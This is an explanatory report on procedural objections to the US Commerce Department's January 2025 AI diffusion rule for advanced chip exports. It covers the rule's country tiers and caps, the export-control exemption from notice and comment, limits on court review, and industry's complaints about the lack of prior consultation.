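# Procedural objections to the January 2025 AI diffusion rule: no prior comment, no allied consultation, and issue in an administration's last week

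## What was issued in January 2025, and by what procedure

Export controls require a seller to obtain a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on civilian goods that also have military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Since October 2022, BIS has restricted sales of the most advanced computer chips used to train and run artificial intelligence models, chiefly to keep the chips out of China. On 13 January 2025, one week before President Joe Biden left office, BIS extended the licence requirement to the whole world in a rule titled "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" (the diffusion rule). Companies, members of Congress and foreign governments objected both to what the rule required and to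 how the administration had made it.

### What the rule did

Under the diffusion rule, exporters needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere, but how easily they could get or avoid needing one depended on which of three tiers the destination was in. Tier 1, as listed by the law firm Covington, was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies located and headquartered there could still receive chips with few limits. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, for which BIS kept its existing presumption of denial. Tier 2 was everyone else, including India, Poland, Israel and Switzerland. BIS capped each tier 2 country at 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. The unit is roughly a chip's operations per second multiplied by the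 bit length of the numbers it works on. BIS would presumptively approve licences until a country reached its cap and deny them afterwards, though a government that gave satisfactory security assurances could have its cap raised to as much as double.

The rule allowed several exceptions to the caps. A single buyer in tier 1 or tier 2 could receive up to 26.9 million units a year without a licence, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put at about 1,700 advanced processors; at that rate the country cap comes to roughly 50,000. Operators of large data centres could apply to become "validated end users", a status that BIS would grant after vetting their security. Tier 1 companies with this status could build almost anywhere outside tier 3, provided they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in tier 1 countries (Mayer Brown, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025).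 A separate national version of the status, also open to tier 2 companies, allowed up to 320,000 processors over two years. The rule also covered the weights of certain AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. Exporting them now required a licence if training had used 10^26 or more computational operations, unless the developer had published them.

### Proposed, interim final and final rules

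A US agency can publish a rule in three forms, and much of the argument about the diffusion rule is about the form BIS chose.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), an agency ordinarily begins with a proposed rule. It publishes a nonbinding draft in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and anyone may send written comments by a deadline. The agency then considers the comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final version, which may differ substantially from the draft. This process is called notice and comment. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, distinguished a draft from a decision by citing an earlier case. A federal standards institute had asked for comments on draft guidance that it planned to revise, and GAO had treated the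 draft as an interim step because it didn't change anyone's rights or obligations.

An interim final rule has legal force from its effective date, and the agency invites comments afterwards rather than beforehand. People can still ask for changes, but they are asking the agency to amend existing law, and it may take its time or leave the rule as it stands. The word "interim" means that the agency is open to revising the rule, which remains fully binding in the meantime. BIS suspended a different interim final rule, on companies affiliated with firms on its restricted lists, for one year by publishing a further rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

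A final rule has legal force and normally ends the rulemaking. Opponents can petition the agency to reopen it, lobby Congress to overturn it or, where the law allows, sue. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a final rule in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China and Macau with case-by-case review.

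The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the diffusion rule as an "Interim final rule; request for comments", relying on an exemption in the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's notice requirement. The bureau never issued a final version.

### Four dates for one rule

People who say that the diffusion rule "came out" in January 2025 may mean any of several events, each with its own legal consequences.

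Public inspection comes first. As a courtesy, the Office of the Federal Register files an advance copy of each document for the public to read before it is printed. It routinely does this at 8:45 a.m. on the day before publication, though an agency can arrange a special filing at another time (Federal Register, *01/24/2025 Public Inspection Issue*, 2025). Only the official published edition gives the public legal notice.

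The sources disagree about when the diffusion rule reached this stage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Public Briefing on Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a short notice inviting people to an online briefing, gives the date as Friday, 10 January. The Federal Register's records point to Monday, 13 January. Its inspection list for that day (Federal Register, 2025) includes the rule, and the official record (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) holds the inspection copy, whose web address contains a time stamp corresponding to 8:45 that morning. BIS may have drafted its notice for an earlier release that was then delayed. OODA Loop's *Biden to Further Limit Nvidia AI Chip Exports in Final Push*, a news brief from that month, relayed a report that the regulations might appear "as soon as Friday". The three-day difference affects none of the procedural complaints.

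Publication followed on Wednesday, 15 January, when the rule filled 41 pages of the Federal Register, from page 4544 to page 4584.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the diffusion rule to take legal effect on 13 January, two days before it appeared in the official edition. BIS announced on its website, in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that it would count exports against each country's cap from 13 January, and that companies able to move quickly could use the new licence exceptions straight away.

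*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), set a compliance date of 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication. It gave people until 15 January 2026, a year after publication, to meet three sets of security requirements covering chips and data, AI-specific cybersecurity, and personnel. Comments were also due on 15 May 2025. BIS said the delay would give affected parties time to learn the rule and comment on it before they had to comply.

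### From first reports to rescission

The life of the rule, from the first press accounts to its removal, ran to just under two years.

- **15 and 16 December 2024.** The Taipei Times (2024) carries a report, from two people familiar with a draft plan, that companies such as Google and Microsoft would become gatekeepers for access to AI chips abroad, possibly within the month. A day later Lin and Fitch (2024), in *U.S. prepares AI chip restrictions to close China's backdoor access*, report that Washington is preparing limits on sales to certain parts of the world.
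- **9 January 2025.** Fortune (2025) describes the latest drafts and mentions months of debate over how quickly and widely to let US chips spread. The White House's National Security Council declines to comment.
- **10 January.** The date BIS gives for public inspection.
- **13 January.** BIS announces the rule, which takes effect the same day.
- **15 January.** The Federal Register publishes the rule and the comment period opens. BIS holds its online briefing, scheduled for one hour from noon.
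- **20 January.** Donald Trump becomes president.
- **13 May.** BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule and plans to rescind it. One version of the press release bears the previous day's date.
- **15 May.** The main compliance date and the deadline for comments. The docket, the public file for the rule, shows 67 comments soon afterwards.
- **12 May 2026.** GAO issues its decision on the non-enforcement announcement, noting that the diffusion rule is still legally in effect.
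- **19 November 2026.** BIS publishes a new rule that formally removes most of the diffusion rule. It keeps, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over certain chips made abroad.

### Three complaints that do not depend on one another

Critics of the diffusion rule's procedure complained that BIS took no public comment before the rule became law, that the administration did not consult allied governments, and that it acted in its last week. These complaints are separate, since a rule can be open to any one of them and not to the others, but critics often voiced them together, which makes them sound like a single complaint about haste.

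BIS rescinded the diffusion rule in November 2026 through an interim final rule that took effect on publication, with 60 days for comments afterwards. The president had more than two years left in office, so the rescission raises the objection about prior comment without the one about timing. Anyone who objects to the diffusion rule solely because the public had no say beforehand has the same objection to its rescission, whatever they think of either policy.

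It is also common for an administration to issue a rule late in its term after taking public comment. The inspection list for 13 January 2025 includes both the diffusion rule and the Department of Health and Human Services' yearly rule on health insurance marketplaces. The department had published a proposal for the marketplace rule the previous October and taken comments on it. The final version was still a midnight rule, the usual name for one that an administration issues between a presidential election and the inauguration of a successor. An incoming president might object to its timing, but insurers had been given a chance to comment.

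Consultation with allies is separate from public comment. If BIS had published its three tiers as a proposed rule in early 2023, read every submission from chipmakers and cloud companies, and issued a final rule that autumn, the Polish or Swiss government might still have learned its tier from the Federal Register. Foreign governments can file public comments, but these are a poor substitute for talks between officials, particularly about how far one government trusts another with sensitive technology. US officials could also have agreed the country lists privately with every ally and then issued the rule without public comment. The allies would then have had little to complain about, but the chipmakers' objection would have remained.

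The administration's defences also have to be judged against each objection separately. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) notes press reports that Biden officials said they had consulted President-elect Trump's team about the rule. If so, that partly answers the complaint about timing, because it bears on whether a major policy took the incoming administration by surprise. It does not answer the complaints that companies had no chance to comment on a draft and that foreign governments were not consulted. The press reports of December 2024 told companies and governments that something was coming, and some of what it might contain, but they did not amount to consultation because they gave nobody an official text to respond to.

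The complaints about prior comment and timing were connected. If BIS had released the same text on 13 January as a proposed rule with a 60-day comment period, the period would have closed in mid-March, and the Trump administration would have decided whether to finalize the rule. To hear from the public first and still make the final decision itself, the Biden administration would have had to publish a draft months earlier.

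## Whether the law required notice before the rule took effect

The APA requires most agencies to take public comments before issuing binding rules, but ECRA exempts export controls from that requirement. BIS could therefore lawfully put the chip controls into effect without first publishing a draft for comment. Whether it could do the same for the new control on AI model weights is less certain. ECRA also left BIS and the president with some other duties.

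### The ordinary duty and its exceptions

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), in section 553 of title 5 of the US Code, generally requires a federal agency to give notice of a proposed rule and accept public comments before issuing it. The agency must also explain the final rule's basis and purpose and normally publish it at least 30 days before it takes effect. If the agency skips these steps, anyone the rule harms can ordinarily sue, and a court can set the rule aside.

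Section 553 has its own exceptions, two of which matter for export controls. The section does not apply to the extent that a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function of the United States. An agency may also skip notice for "good cause", meaning that notice would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, if it explains why in the rule. A similar exception covers the 30-day wait. BIS used that exception in *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020), a rule on classified material in court cases about export controls, arguing that the rule should take effect immediately to keep unauthorized people from seeing the material.

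The foreign affairs exception seems to fit export controls, but its limits are uncertain. Because many domestic rules affect foreigners, some courts have required agencies to show that public rulemaking would have clearly undesirable international consequences. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio tried to settle the question with a notice declaring that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, data and technology across the border are a foreign affairs function. Trade lawyers interviewed for Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected judges to decide the question for themselves. A former official told the publication that the notice was unlikely to change how agencies issue export control rules in the near term, partly because ECRA already addressed the APA.

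If BIS had relied on the APA's exceptions alone, it would have had a fair argument under the foreign affairs exception, because publishing a draft would have shown foreign governments the American opening position before any talks on the security assurances that could raise their caps. The good cause exception would have been harder to establish, because BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply, longer than many comment periods. BIS might have replied that a draft would prompt buyers to stockpile chips before the caps took legal effect. It had guarded against stockpiling during the 120 days by counting exports against the caps from 13 January, which it could not have done under a proposed rule.

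BIS did not have to win either argument, because Congress had given it a much broader exemption.

### What ECRA removed

The exemption is in section 4821(a) of title 50, which the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) reproduces. It exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter", meaning the part of ECRA that authorizes export controls, from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of the APA. Unlike the APA's good-cause exception, it does not require BIS to show urgency or give reasons. Its only exceptions concern civil penalties, for which ECRA separately guarantees a hearing.

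| APA sections | What they ordinarily provide | What their removal means for export controls |
|---|---|---|
| 551 | Definitions, including those of "rule" and "order" | The APA's categories do not govern BIS's export control functions |
| 553 | Notice, comment, a statement of reasons, the 30-day wait and a right to petition for changes | BIS can issue a binding rule with immediate effect |
| 554 to 557 | Procedures for formal hearings | Companies get these hearings in penalty cases, but not over a rule or a refused licence |
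| 558 and 559 | Safeguards in licensing, and a presumption that later laws leave the APA intact unless they expressly override it | The APA's licensing safeguards do not apply; ECRA's override is express |
| 701 to 706 | A right to sue, temporary court orders, and the grounds on which a court can set agency action aside | Opponents cannot bring an ordinary APA suit against the rule |

The exemption does not cover section 552, which contains the Freedom of Information Act and requires agencies to publish generally applicable rules in the Federal Register. BIS therefore still had to publish the diffusion rule, though it did not have to publish a draft first.

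The exemption from section 553 also relieves the agency of having to estimate what its rule will cost small exporters. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires an agency to analyse a rule's effects on small businesses only if the law requires it to publish a proposed rule. In its 2020 rule, BIS stated that no law required notice and that it had therefore prepared no such analysis.

BIS has read section 4821(a) the same way under presidents of both parties. The Biden administration relied on the section's exemption for the diffusion rule. The Trump administration cited it in BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which prolonged the pause in the rule on companies affiliated with restricted firms. BIS wrote there that it could make the changes "in a final rule without prior notice and comment". The statute's text supports that reading.

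### The loss of ordinary court review

For anyone hoping to overturn the diffusion rule, losing sections 701 to 706 mattered at least as much as losing the right to comment. Those sections give people a general right to challenge federal agencies in court. Under section 706, judges can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice lets them ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons. They can also do so if the agency ignored a legally required procedure.

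A chipmaker that thought the country caps rested on poor evidence could not use the APA to make BIS defend them or to enforce the procedural duties that ECRA imposes. Those duties can still bind BIS even though no private party has a practical way to enforce them.

A company can still sue by arguing either that BIS violated the Constitution or that it acted "ultra vires", meaning beyond any power Congress gave it. Ultra vires claims rarely succeed. In *FedEx v. Department of Commerce* (2022), FedEx argued that ECRA did not empower the department to hold carriers liable for customers' shipments that the carriers did not know were illegal. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against FedEx because it had not shown a plain violation of a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. An ordinary mistake in reading the law would not have been enough.

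Moloney (2025) raises related concerns about the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties to whom exports require a licence. Moloney writes that BIS relies on broad terms such as "national security" to add names, and that its listings often lack transparency and face limited judicial review. Moloney is concerned partly because courts have become less willing to accept agencies' readings of broad statutes since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret ambiguous laws for themselves. It is unclear how much that decision would help someone challenging an export control, because the Court based its ruling on section 706 of the APA, which ECRA makes inapplicable.

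### What Congress used to say about public comment

The exemption is older than ECRA. The Export Administration Act of 1979 excluded export controls from the same sections of the APA, but in that act Congress also declared its intent that, "to the extent practicable", regulations imposing export controls should appear "in proposed form with meaningful opportunity for public comment before taking effect" (50 U.S.C. § 4615(b), *Administrative procedure and judicial review*).

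Congress also provided for urgent cases. If a regulation took effect immediately, the agency was to give the public a meaningful chance to comment afterwards and reissue the regulation in final form once it had fully considered the comments.

Section 4615(b) was weaker than the APA's rule because it stated an intent rather than a requirement, and the words "to the extent practicable" left the decision largely to officials. After amendments in the 1980s, the old Act let a company appeal to the courts against a civil penalty or an emergency order suspending its export privileges, but it provided no similar appeal against a regulation. Even so, section 4615(b) gave critics an official standard to cite when they asked the department why publishing a proposed rule had been impracticable, or when its answer was poor.

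ECRA repealed most of the old Act in 2018, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*. It kept the exemption almost word for word but dropped the statement about proposed rules, and section 4821 contains nothing like it. Section 4615(b) was among the provisions repealed. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed the 1979 Act among the diffusion rule's sources of authority, but all that remains of that Act is a few provisions on sanctions, chiefly for the spread of missiles and of chemical and biological weapons.

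ECRA also provides for keeping the public informed of changes in export control policy, but informing people of a decision is different from consulting them. Another passage of the statute calls for export controls to be "transparent, predictable, and timely" and flexible enough to adapt. The Bureau of Industry and Security quoted it in the diffusion rule as a reason for delaying compliance. A critic could have cited the same passage in favour of publishing a draft, but it does not prescribe any particular procedure.

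Courts often presume that when Congress rewrites a statute and leaves out a provision, it meant to change the law. On that view, Congress has not expected BIS to publish export controls in draft where practicable since 2018. The drafters may also have dropped the provision because they considered it unenforceable. Either way, a challenger in January 2025 could not rely on it.

If section 4615(b) had still been in force, the diffusion rule would have met it only in part. BIS invited comments after issuing the rule, but it would also have had to show that publishing a proposal first was impracticable, and it never reissued the rule in final form. Two days before the comment period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so it was more responsible than the Biden administration for the lack of a final version.

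### The case for ending the exemption

Export lawyers questioned the exemption long before AI chips existed. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on how agencies should work, addressed the subject in Recommendation 91-2. It called for fairer procedure and judicial review in the Commerce Department's export control proceedings.

Supporters of wider review argued at the time that it would keep the department faithful to what Congress intended and prevent needless harm to American exporters and to American technology's position in world markets. They accepted that, because export controls serve security and foreign policy, lawsuits could expose sensitive information or delay an urgent restriction.

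Secrecy and urgency are real concerns, but they don't seem to require an exemption this broad. The APA already allows agencies to skip notice for foreign affairs and for good cause, and courts have ways of handling classified evidence, as BIS's 2020 rule illustrates. Without the exemption, BIS could still have acted quickly when it needed to, but it would have had to explain why, and a judge could have checked the explanation. Congress had these arguments available when it wrote ECRA, 27 years after the recommendation, but kept the exemption.

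### The duties that remained

Section 4821(c) of ECRA does require the president to notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees in advance of any proposed amendments to the export regulations, and to explain the amendments' intent and rationale. In this provision, "proposed amendments" means changes that the administration plans to make. The provision does not require a proposed rule in the APA's sense.

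Section 4821(c) requires notice to congressional committees but sets no minimum period, so a briefing shortly before release might satisfy it. It gives the committees no power to block or delay a rule, and the administration need not show the text to the public. The White House would have broken the law if it had given the committees no notice at all, though they would probably have had to pursue the matter themselves.

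The Paperwork Reduction Act also still applied. It requires agencies to get White House approval before they make people fill in forms or file reports, normally after inviting comments on the burden. The Act was relevant to the diffusion rule because approved data centre operators would have had to report their chip holdings to the Bureau of Industry and Security every February and August. But comments under the Act concern the time and cost of the paperwork, not policy choices such as whether Poland belongs in tier 2.

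Executive Order 12866, which President Bill Clinton issued in 1993, requires agencies to send "significant" rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's budget office, before publishing them. The order exempts most rules on foreign affairs, but not those on exports of non-defence goods. The Federal Register marks the diffusion rule as significant, so it needed this White House review.

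Review of this kind can stop a rule. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) describes one that BIS submitted on 26 February 2026 and withdrew on 13 March. According to the government's regulatory agenda, BIS intended that rule to replace parts of the diffusion rule with a more streamlined system. However, the review takes place mostly among officials, and companies do not ordinarily see the draft. The order urges agencies to give the public a meaningful chance to comment on proposed rules, in most cases for at least 60 days. But it also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not have used it to block the diffusion rule.

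### Model weights and the separate comment requirement

The best argument that BIS broke the law comes from another part of ECRA. Section 4817 requires the government to run a continuing interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not already covered by certain existing controls. The Commerce Department must then restrict their export. According to Cremean (2026), this expands ECRA's focus, but economic considerations limit the expansion. For example, officials have to weigh how a control would affect the technology's development in the United States.

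The process under section 4817 must include a notice and comment period. Because ECRA itself imposes that requirement, the exemption from the APA in section 4821(a) does not remove it. If section 4817 governed a control in the diffusion rule, BIS could not avoid taking comments by citing that exemption.

The argument that the law required notice is weak for chips, because the diffusion rule extended existing controls to more destinations. It is stronger for model weights, because BIS had not controlled them before and created a new entry on its control list, 4E091, to cover them. BIS had also included AI and machine learning among its examples of possible emerging technologies in November 2018, when it asked the public how to identify such technologies.

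BIS had a good reply, which was that section 4817 does not make its process the only way to add something new to the control list. GAO explains that ECRA separately gives the Commerce Department general authority to maintain the list and require licences for the items on it. BIS cited ECRA as a whole in the diffusion rule (sections 4801 to 4852), so those citations do not commit it to having acted under section 4817.

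BIS might also have cited the comments it took in 2018, but that argument would have been less convincing. People who answered a general question about machine learning had no opportunity to discuss a threshold of 10^26 operations, or whether the United States should control models that foreign companies train abroad on American chips.

BIS probably had the stronger argument, because its general power over the control list is broad and a court hearing an ultra vires claim would look for a clear prohibition. Even a successful challenge would have threatened only the control on model weights, leaving the tiers and the country caps in place.

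### Whether the exemption could cover so large a rule

A challenger could also argue that Congress never meant the exemption to cover a rule on this scale. Many export controls concern particular goods, companies or destinations, whereas the diffusion rule rationed an important commercial product among most of the world's countries. The exemption covers only functions exercised under ECRA's export control provisions, so the challenger could say that such broad rationing was not one of those functions and that BIS therefore had to follow the APA.

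The statute's text weighs against this argument. Section 4812 authorizes the regulation of exports, re-exports and transfers of items under US jurisdiction, as BIS noted in its November 2026 rule on affiliates. Section 4821(a) has no exception for rules with large economic effects, and Congress could have written one, since it wrote exceptions for penalties into the same sentence. The argument is also partly circular. To show that the exemption did not apply, the challenger would first have to show that BIS lacked the power to issue the rule, and a rule issued without that power fails whether or not the agency took comments.

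The rule's breadth is a more persuasive argument that BIS should have chosen to consult than that the law required it to. A rule that reaches every country and much of the computing industry is likely to have effects that officials cannot foresee by themselves. No court ruled on the legal argument.

### Claims of illegality and claims of bad practice

Most of the procedural criticism did not depend on BIS having broken the law. Jeannette Chu of the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC), a business association, said its members supported the effort to address national security but were concerned that BIS had apparently developed the rule "outside of standard rulemaking procedures". That is a fair description of what happened, but not an allegation of illegality, because ECRA allowed BIS to depart from those procedures.

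The same is true of the complaints about allies and timing. ECRA states a preference for controls that other countries join, but section 4821 does not require BIS to consult them before it issues a rule. A president also keeps the power to regulate until the term ends. To base a legal claim on any of these objections, a critic would have needed something more specific, such as proof that the White House never notified the two committees or a convincing case that section 4817 covered model weights.

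Section 4821(a) allowed BIS to issue the rule without notice and comment, but it did not forbid the agency to publish a proposal first. BIS could have released the tiers and caps as a draft, or sought comments on the novel parts while putting the urgent ones into effect. Its defenders therefore have to explain why using the exemption for this rule was wise, as well as why it was legal.

The Trump administration also introduced new licence requirements without prior comment in November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule that formally rescinded the diffusion rule, imposed them on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

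## Industry's objection that no one was asked to comment first

For nearly a month before BIS released the rule, American chipmakers, cloud companies and their trade associations complained that it was about to become law before they could comment on the text. Some wanted BIS to issue a proposed rule first, and others wanted no caps at all. They agreed that officials would make expensive mistakes if they did not hear from companies first, and several of the rule's provisions support that claim.

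### What the critics asked for

On 19 December 2024, Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of the software and cloud company Oracle, published a detailed attack on the draft rule, *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024). He described a draft of more than 200 pages, called the country quotas its worst idea and complained that BIS would put it into force within weeks without consulting industry. The next day, five trade associations wrote to President Biden's chief of staff and national security adviser, asking the administration to reconsider the controls and follow a standard rulemaking process. One of the five, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), published the letter as *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024).

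The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, made the most precise procedural request. On 7 January its chief executive, Jason Oxman, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to ask for a proposed rule instead of an interim final one. He warned that rushing such a complex rule "could have significant adverse consequences" (Freifeld, *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access*). Granting the request would have left the final decision to the Trump administration.

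Six associations, including ITI, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC), wrote to President Biden on 13 January. Their letter, NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), asked him to "immediately cease publication" of last-minute rules that agencies had developed without consulting industry. BIS had already released the diffusion rule that day, so the request could affect only its official publication two days later and other rules still to come, including one on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. BIS went ahead with publication. The associations also complained that the administration was demanding immediate compliance, but the diffusion rule gave exporters 120 days. The complaint fitted a December rule on memory and chipmaking equipment better, since that rule had taken effect at once.

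The Semiconductor Industry Association and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, also issued statements the same day. In the association's *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), its chief executive, John Neuffer, said that the administration had acted "without any meaningful input from industry". Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, said that the rule was "drafted in secret and without proper legislative review".

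In short, the critics argued that BIS should have asked for comments before making the rule binding, because the rule was complex and applied worldwide. In their view, companies had facts about chips, data centres and supply chains that officials lacked, and would have supplied them if BIS had published a draft. If the rule contained mistakes, American firms would lose customers who might never come back. The critics also had money at stake, so each step of their argument needs checking.

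### How complex and how broad the rule was

The rule was complex. It amended ten parts of the export regulations, created three licence exceptions and split the approved status for data centres into two types. Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls* quotes Raimondo as saying "this is very hard, and no rule is perfect".

BIS and the industry disagreed about the rule's breadth. BIS wrote that the controls would "address only the starkest risks" at the frontier of AI and leave the vast majority of the technology alone. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), in comments filed that April, called this "simply incorrect" and said the rule covered mainstream products, including consumer ones. Nvidia had also complained about controls on technology found in gaming PCs.

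The complaint about gaming chips was overstated. Powerful gaming chips fell under the worldwide licence requirement, but BIS widened an existing exception so that sellers could export chips not meant for data centres almost anywhere outside tier 3 without a licence.

The critics' objection was stronger for data-centre chips. The White House said that the overwhelming majority of orders would fall under the licence exception for small quantities. But a seller using that exception had to obtain a certificate from the buyer and send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping, and could not use it for sales through a distributor. Many small orders would therefore have been exempt from the caps but still required paperwork, and some would have needed a licence.

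### What officials knew about the market

In the rule's preamble, BIS described a year of work with experts from the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the intelligence agencies. It also described an extensive analysis of how large the computing clusters used to train leading AI models were likely to become. It did not mention any consultation with companies. The preamble suggests that BIS had studied frontier AI development closely, but gives less reason to think that officials understood ordinary sales, repairs and deliveries.

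BIS's paperwork estimate is one reason for doubt. BIS expected the rule to generate 800 additional submissions but did not explain the figure, which seems low for a worldwide licensing system in which even a small exempt order could require a certificate.

The five associations that wrote in December also complained that the administration had, as they understood it, labelled the rule "not economically significant", although the AI industry was worth many times the $200 million threshold. The stakes were large, but the associations misread the threshold, which is set in a presidential order on regulatory review and measures a rule's yearly effect on the economy, not the size of the industry. Crossing it obliges an agency to analyse costs and benefits more fully, but not to take comments first.

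Companies also lacked facts about the rule. In the same letter, the associations said that exporters would have to add up worldwide sales, including those of foreign competitors, to know whether a country had reached its cap. Under the rule as issued, BIS would keep the count itself, using purchase orders from licence applications, and post updates on its website. Either BIS had changed the draft or the associations had misunderstood it. The administration had not published the text they were working from and was still revising it. Glueck wrote on 5 January that companies would have 60 days to comply, but BIS eventually gave them 120. If BIS had published an official draft, both sides could have argued about the same text.

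### Mistakes that comments would probably have caught

The Semiconductor Industry Association's April comments are the best guide to what BIS would have heard if it had asked for comments earlier. The association opposed much of the rule and had a strong incentive to list many faults, but readers can check many of them against the rule's text.

One concerned repairs. The rule's manufacturing exception let companies ship controlled chips without a licence for "development", "production" or storage. The association pointed out that the export regulations count maintenance, repair and refurbishment as "use", so the exception did not cover them. A company sending a faulty server to a workshop in Mexico, a tier 2 country, would have needed a licence unless another exception applied. BIS had said the manufacturing exception was meant to limit the rule's effect on supply chains, so the omission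 looks like an oversight. Companies that repair servers would very probably have noticed it in a draft, and BIS could have fixed it with a few words.

Another concerned the yearly allowance of about 1,700 processors that the rule gave each "ultimate consignee". Elsewhere in the export regulations, that term means the main party abroad that receives the goods. For this one exception, the binding text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule defined it as the ultimate parent company that owns them, while the preamble described it as the entity that owns them. If a corporate group had ten subsidiaries that each owned their own chips, the group would get one allowance under the binding text, but the preamble could be read as giving it ten. The bureau may well have chosen the parent company deliberately, to stop groups from splitting their orders, but commenters would probably still have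 persuaded it to use a different term and make the preamble match.

The rule was also unclear about replacement chips, although industry had raised the issue publicly before its release. Eight days earlier, in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, the Oracle executive Glueck (2025) asked whether replacing old hardware would count towards a country's cap. BIS wrote in the preamble that chips lost to damage, failure or resale would no longer count. But under the binding text, BIS would measure progress towards the cap by totalling the chips it had licensed to each country since the start of 2025, and the text did not mention subtracting any. In April the Semiconductor Industry Association was still complaining that the caps made no allowance for one-for-one replacement of failed parts. A comment period would have put the question on the official record, though because of the exemption in ECRA,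 BIS would have had no enforceable duty to answer it.

Comments would have been less likely to change the rule where BIS had made a deliberate choice. The association objected that India and Luxembourg had the same cap. BIS knew that India was bigger, but it had set uniform caps partly to encourage companies to apply for approved status, which would let them buy more. Commenters might have persuaded BIS that this was a bad policy, but they would not have pointed out anything it had overlooked.

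Companies commenting on a draft of the diffusion rule could not have spotted another problem unless they had also seen a separate rule that BIS issued that same week. That rule made chip foundries treat many unfinished wafers as controlled AI chips. The association calculated that the two rules together could count the same computing power several times as wafers moved between countries. In its example, 0.9 million units of processing performance became 2.7 million. This would have affected only shipments outside the manufacturing exception, since shipments under it did not count towards the caps.

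### How costly the mistakes would have been

BIS could legally correct its mistakes quickly. DLA Piper's *Commerce Department unveils new rules on responsible diffusion of artificial intelligence technology* (2025) notes that the second rule that week also amended two licence exceptions. Changing new provisions within days suggests haste, but it also shows that an interim final rule is easy to change.

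The critics were more worried about losing customers. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that foreign buyers unable to rely on American supplies would design their systems around other companies' chips. It added that the caps would encourage companies to apply for licences early and for more chips than they needed, and that one large cloud company could use up a country's entire allowance. These effects are plausible, and some could have begun before the compliance date because companies plan data centres years ahead. Nvidia said on the day of the release that the rule was "already undercutting U.S. interests", but gave no figures. BIS never enforced the caps, so there is no record of what they would have cost.

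The risk of lasting damage therefore depended on how long the mistakes stayed in force. A missing word in the repair provision would have done little harm if BIS had corrected it by May. The caps could have done much more harm, but companies objected to their policy as well as their drafting.

### Whether the administration consulted companies

The administration denied ignoring industry. Raimondo told reporters that the Commerce Department had "taken pains" to consult companies and lawmakers before publishing the rule. National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said that agencies had met several times over eight months to write the restrictions and had considered private-sector input each time. In the remarks Export Compliance Daily reported, neither official named a company or said that any had seen a draft.

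Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rules without success, according to Fortune (2025), and Glueck plainly knew the draft well. Members of Congress knew about it too. On 2 January the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) wrote to Raimondo supporting the framework by name and recommending strict limits on dealings with companies tied to the party (*Letter to Secretary Raimondo Calling For Redlines*, 2025). Nvidia's charge of secret drafting is therefore true only in the sense that BIS did not publish a draft. Its complaint about "legislative review" is weaker still, because Congress does not have to approve export controls before they take effect.

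Some of the critics' statements are compatible with Raimondo's and Sullivan's. The Semiconductor Industry Association said in January that there had been no "meaningful" input and in April that there had been no "formal" consultation. Both claims could be true even if officials met companies many times. Two other statements conflict directly with the officials' accounts. Glueck wrote that there had been "no consultation or comment period", and the six associations told the president that BIS had not consulted industry. On the evidence available, officials probably listened to companies' views on chip controls but did not systematically ask them whether this text would work. Officials could have learned from lobbyists that Oracle disliked quotas, but they were much less likely to learn that the rule left out repairs.

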